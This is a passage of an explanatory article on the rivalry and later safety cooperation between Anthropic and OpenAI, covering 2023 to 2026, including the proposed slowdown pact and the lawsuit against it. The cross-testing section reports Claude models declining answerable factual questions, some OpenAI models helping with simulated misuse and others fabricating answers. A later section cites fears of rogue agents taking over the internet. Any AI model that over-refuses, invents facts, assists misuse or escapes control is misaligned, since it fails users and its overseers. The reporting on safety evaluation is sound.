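Reuters also suggests that the rivalry still affects how quickly AI tools come out. Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of Arena, which ranks AI models, called it "all-out war" and said that whenever one company releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

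This is weaker evidence than the ChatGPT story. Angelopoulos sees the releases but not the decisions behind them, and two companies that each finish new models every few months will often release them close together by chance. Google, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and several Chinese developers now also compete with OpenAI, and they would pressure it even if Anthropic did not exist.

### The OpenAI board's approach to Amodei

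On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and approached Amodei about replacing him. According to The Information, the directors raised a possible merger of the two companies while trying to persuade him to take the job. The other candidates included Nat Friedman, formerly of the software site GitHub; Alex Wang of Scale AI; and Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who became interim chief executive.

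By 2023, OpenAI's directors had lost confidence in Altman and wanted Amodei to run the company. He was an obvious choice because he had lost confidence in Altman years earlier, and in 2020 he had asked to report directly to the board.

The Information reported that the idea "didn't get very far" but didn't explain why. Reuters reported that week that Amodei had turned down both the job and the merger. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, testified in his 2025 deposition that he had been very unhappy about the proposal but that the other directors were considerably more supportive. He said it ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and that he did not know which side had contacted the other first.

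A merger faced several likely obstacles. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic and would not have wanted it absorbed by a company so closely tied to Microsoft. Microsoft also had to approve any merger, under a provision that had infuriated Amodei in 2019 and that he had fought as an OpenAI executive. Most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave unless Altman came back, so Amodei might have taken over a company with very few people in it.

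Altman returned within five days. Amodei's refusal to take control of OpenAI in 2023 counts against the view that he left mainly to gain power, although the offer was so risky that even a very ambitious person could sensibly have declined it.

### Researchers who moved to Anthropic

Jan Leike, who had taken charge of alignment at OpenAI around the time Anthropic's founders left, resigned and joined Anthropic in May 2024. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a social media post in which he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Many outsiders had attributed a similar complaint to the Amodeis in 2020.

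John Schulman, one of OpenAI's eleven founders, followed in August. In a note to colleagues, reproduced in the forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

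Departing employees often say kind things about a former employer, but Schulman could have left this sentence out. He and Leike had worked on related problems at the same company and left within three months of each other, yet they disagreed about whether its leaders took safety seriously. Leike had run a team that competed with products for computing power and attention, which may have given him a worse view of those leaders.

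Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, after about six months, to join Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. He called the opportunity "extremely compelling" and thanked Amodei, Leike and Jared Kaplan for their support.

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in 2026. He had left OpenAI in 2024 to start an education company.

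Only Leike explained his move as a rejection of Altman, though commentators sometimes interpret all three moves that way. Schulman's move is closer to ordinary competition for staff, in which a researcher chooses the laboratory that offers the most interesting work.

### Cooperation on safety

The two companies were cooperating through formal channels by 2023. That July, both made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and together with Google and Microsoft they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. Membership requires little personal trust, because staff can exchange information about common dangers, such as people trying to use chatbots to make weapons, without their chief executives speaking.

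In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which helped too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, up to 70% of the time in one test. OpenAI's own reasoning models declined less often but made more things up.

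The results showed strengths and weaknesses in both companies' models. Although Anthropic markets itself as the safer choice, it published evidence that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models.

Goldman writes that the companies have tested each other's models before release. The models in the 2025 exercise, however, were already on sale, so those tests could not have stopped a dangerous launch. They could still reveal problems the developer had missed, since a company tends to test for failures it has already thought of.

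A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's staff from Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using the model to build competing products. It said OpenAI could keep using Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The companies could evidently separate commercial rivalry from safety work when the work was narrow and the benefit to both sides was clear.

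### The public quarrels of early 2026

The personal hostility became much more visible in February 2026, when Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials attacking OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot. The commercials did not name OpenAI, but showed an AI interrupting its personal advice to promote a product. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", and said OpenAI would never run ads in the way the commercials showed.

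This was mainly a commercial dispute. OpenAI has more than 900 million users, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. A huge number of them pay nothing, and advertising is one of the few ways to earn money from them. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so it could promise to do without ads at little cost. Whether a chatbot that earns money from advertisers will give impartial advice is still a real question, but Anthropic chose to raise it in the most expensive advertising slot on American television.

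Later that month Altman and Amodei both attended an AI summit in New Delhi. At the end, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the technology leaders on stage joined hands and raised them, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, awkwardly touched elbows instead. Although this had no effect on either company, it happened on camera and is some of the best-documented evidence of how they felt about each other.

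The dispute over the Pentagon was more serious. Anthropic and the US Defense Department had been arguing over limits on how the military could use Claude, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and failed to agree. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic sued the Trump administration after the government barred it from doing business with the Pentagon.

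That day Amodei wrote an angry Slack message to Anthropic's employees, and it leaked the following week. He called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and described many of Altman's statements as "straight up lies" and "gaslighting", according to Goldman. He also called the messaging "an example of who they really are".

Amodei had already complained of Altman's "gaslighting" at OpenAI, according to Hao. Both times, he accused Altman of making reassuring statements about safety that did not match a contract Altman had agreed to. In 2026, Amodei may therefore have been reacting as much to his memory of 2019 as to the Pentagon deal. He was also writing within hours of a government decision that threatened his company's business, when he was unlikely to give a competitor the benefit of the doubt.

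Altman explained his motives differently. In a social media post quoted by DT Next, he said OpenAI had been trying to calm the situation and "avoid a much worse outcome", but should not have rushed out the announcement on a Friday. He admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", but did not concede that the agreement itself was wrong. At least one OpenAI employee quit and went to Anthropic.

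Amodei also retreated a little. On 5 March, after the leak, he publicly apologised for the tone of his message and said it did not reflect his considered views. But in June he told Bloomberg, in calmer language, that people he had worked for at OpenAI were not honest about their motives. So he probably regretted the wording and the leak more than the criticism.

This quarrel combined the three kinds of conflict more completely than any other since 2020. The companies disagreed about what an AI company should refuse to do for a military. One company lost a valuable customer to the other. Amodei had also long been convinced that Altman could not be trusted to describe his own agreements accurately.

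Amodei was even harsher in private. To Vima reports that in messages to colleagues he compared the court case between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and likened OpenAI and other competitors to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. He also called Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a group supporting President Donald Trump "evil", which shows that his quarrel with Brockman had continued long after they stopped working together.

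These reports may make the hostility look more one-sided than it is. Journalists obtained Amodei's internal messages but have published much less of what Altman writes about Amodei to his own staff.

### The race to go public

By the spring the companies were also competing for revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly three times Anthropic's. By early March 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion, Goldman reported.

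OpenAI's leaders disputed that comparison. In an April memo, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser told employees that OpenAI considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic sells some of its services through Amazon and Google, which keep part of what customers pay. Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only what is left after paying Microsoft.

Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI would record $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but Anthropic's revenue looks 25% higher. Anthropic told Reuters that it follows established accounting practice, because it is the main seller and the cloud companies are only distributors. Accountants allow both methods, depending on who controls the service before the customer gets it, so the difference doesn't mean that either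 company is lying.

Dresser wrote the memo partly to reassure employees demoralised by Anthropic's growth, two people told Reuters. Her memo shows that not every accusation of dishonesty between the companies goes back to 2020, since two competitors preparing to sell shares would have had this argument even if their founders had never met.

Both companies wanted to go public first. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D. A. Davidson, said that the first to do so would set the pattern for how AI developers report their finances. Many advisers expected OpenAI to be first, as it had told some investors that it might go public as early as September. But on 1 June Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially with regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later.

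Executives at each company pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans. Some banks were working for both and had to put barriers between their teams to prevent leaks. The rivalry also caused trouble inside OpenAI, where Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether the company could meet the obligations of going public, according to the copy of the Reuters article in Daily Sabah.

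### Common ground on slowing down

Three months later, Altman and Amodei publicly agreed on something important. In early September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of AI's danger to humanity, which led to a surge of public and congressional concern. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories.

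The next morning Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He pointed to a recent incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and said it could have been far worse.

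Altman responded two and a half hours later, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", though he might have taken offence at that example. Musk had already written that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Berkowitz (2026) gives these times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* and describes four laboratories that rarely agree on anything putting aside years of feuds.

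Amodei's most concrete proposal was that leading developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman called the proposal a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for several weeks.

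This arrangement suits companies whose leaders do not believe each other. Amodei's most specific complaints from his years at OpenAI were about things he could not check, such as what Altman had said to Microsoft or which customers had access to GPT-3. If an independent team can observe safety procedures and report publicly, he does not have to take Altman's word about them. The scheme's value depends on details that neither man had settled as of 12 September, including who chooses the evaluators and whether the company can dismiss them.

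The exchange was less spontaneous than it looked. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026). Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic must therefore have been talking in August, while both companies were still preparing to sell shares and only two months after Amodei had publicly questioned the honesty of OpenAI's leaders.

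They still disagreed about the government's role. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels in Amodei's plan. The first is the outside evaluators. The second is for developers in democratic countries to coordinate, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is agreements with authoritarian governments, ranging from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared the last idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

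Amodei also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking the law. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an exemption. They differ mostly over whether the waiver should come first. Getting it first would protect the companies from lawsuits, but Altman's approach could produce results sooner if Congress took years to act.

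Critics doubted both companies' motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the two companies to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they did not, the call to slow down was an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

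The company in the lead gains most from a general slowdown because it keeps its lead, so Amodei's proposal is weak evidence of self-sacrifice. But this does not explain why Altman agreed, since OpenAI was trying to catch up. He may have been alarmed by the incidents of that summer, and he may also have wanted to head off tougher laws. OpenAI also had less to lose than usual by slowing down, because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui reported that it had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because existing customers were using so much computing power.

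On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the agreement in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want an injunction and three times their losses.

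The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

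The companies' obvious defence is that agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing on a pace. On 12 September nobody named a speed, a date or a model to hold back. Lehane's statement about weeks of joint work could be more damaging, depending on what the staff discussed. If they only compared safety tests, then the plaintiffs have a weak case and the companies also did very little to slow anything down.

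### Anthropic's stock-market debut

Anthropic won the race to the stock market partly because OpenAI withdrew from it. In an interview released the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. His earlier argument with Friar suggests another possible reason, that the company was not ready.

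Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised about $81.3 billion, according to 钛媒体. That beat SpaceX's record of $75 billion, set earlier in the year. More than 1,200 institutions had applied to buy shares, and over half received none. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, more than four times the March figure.

The listing makes a slowdown harder. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing, half of it before the end of 2030, and it now has public shareholders who expect it to earn enough to cover the bills. It can earn a lot by selling existing models while it develops new ones more slowly, but only if its competitors do not overtake it in the meantime. This gives Anthropic a strong commercial reason to want an agreement with OpenAI that both sides can verify.

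By early December the two companies were still working out what such an agreement would measure. In the exchange between Jakub Pachocki and Kaplan over pretraining loss, both companies released numbers they would normally keep secret from each other. Kaplan's figures covered an internal model more capable than any Anthropic was selling, so the company had continued to build models.
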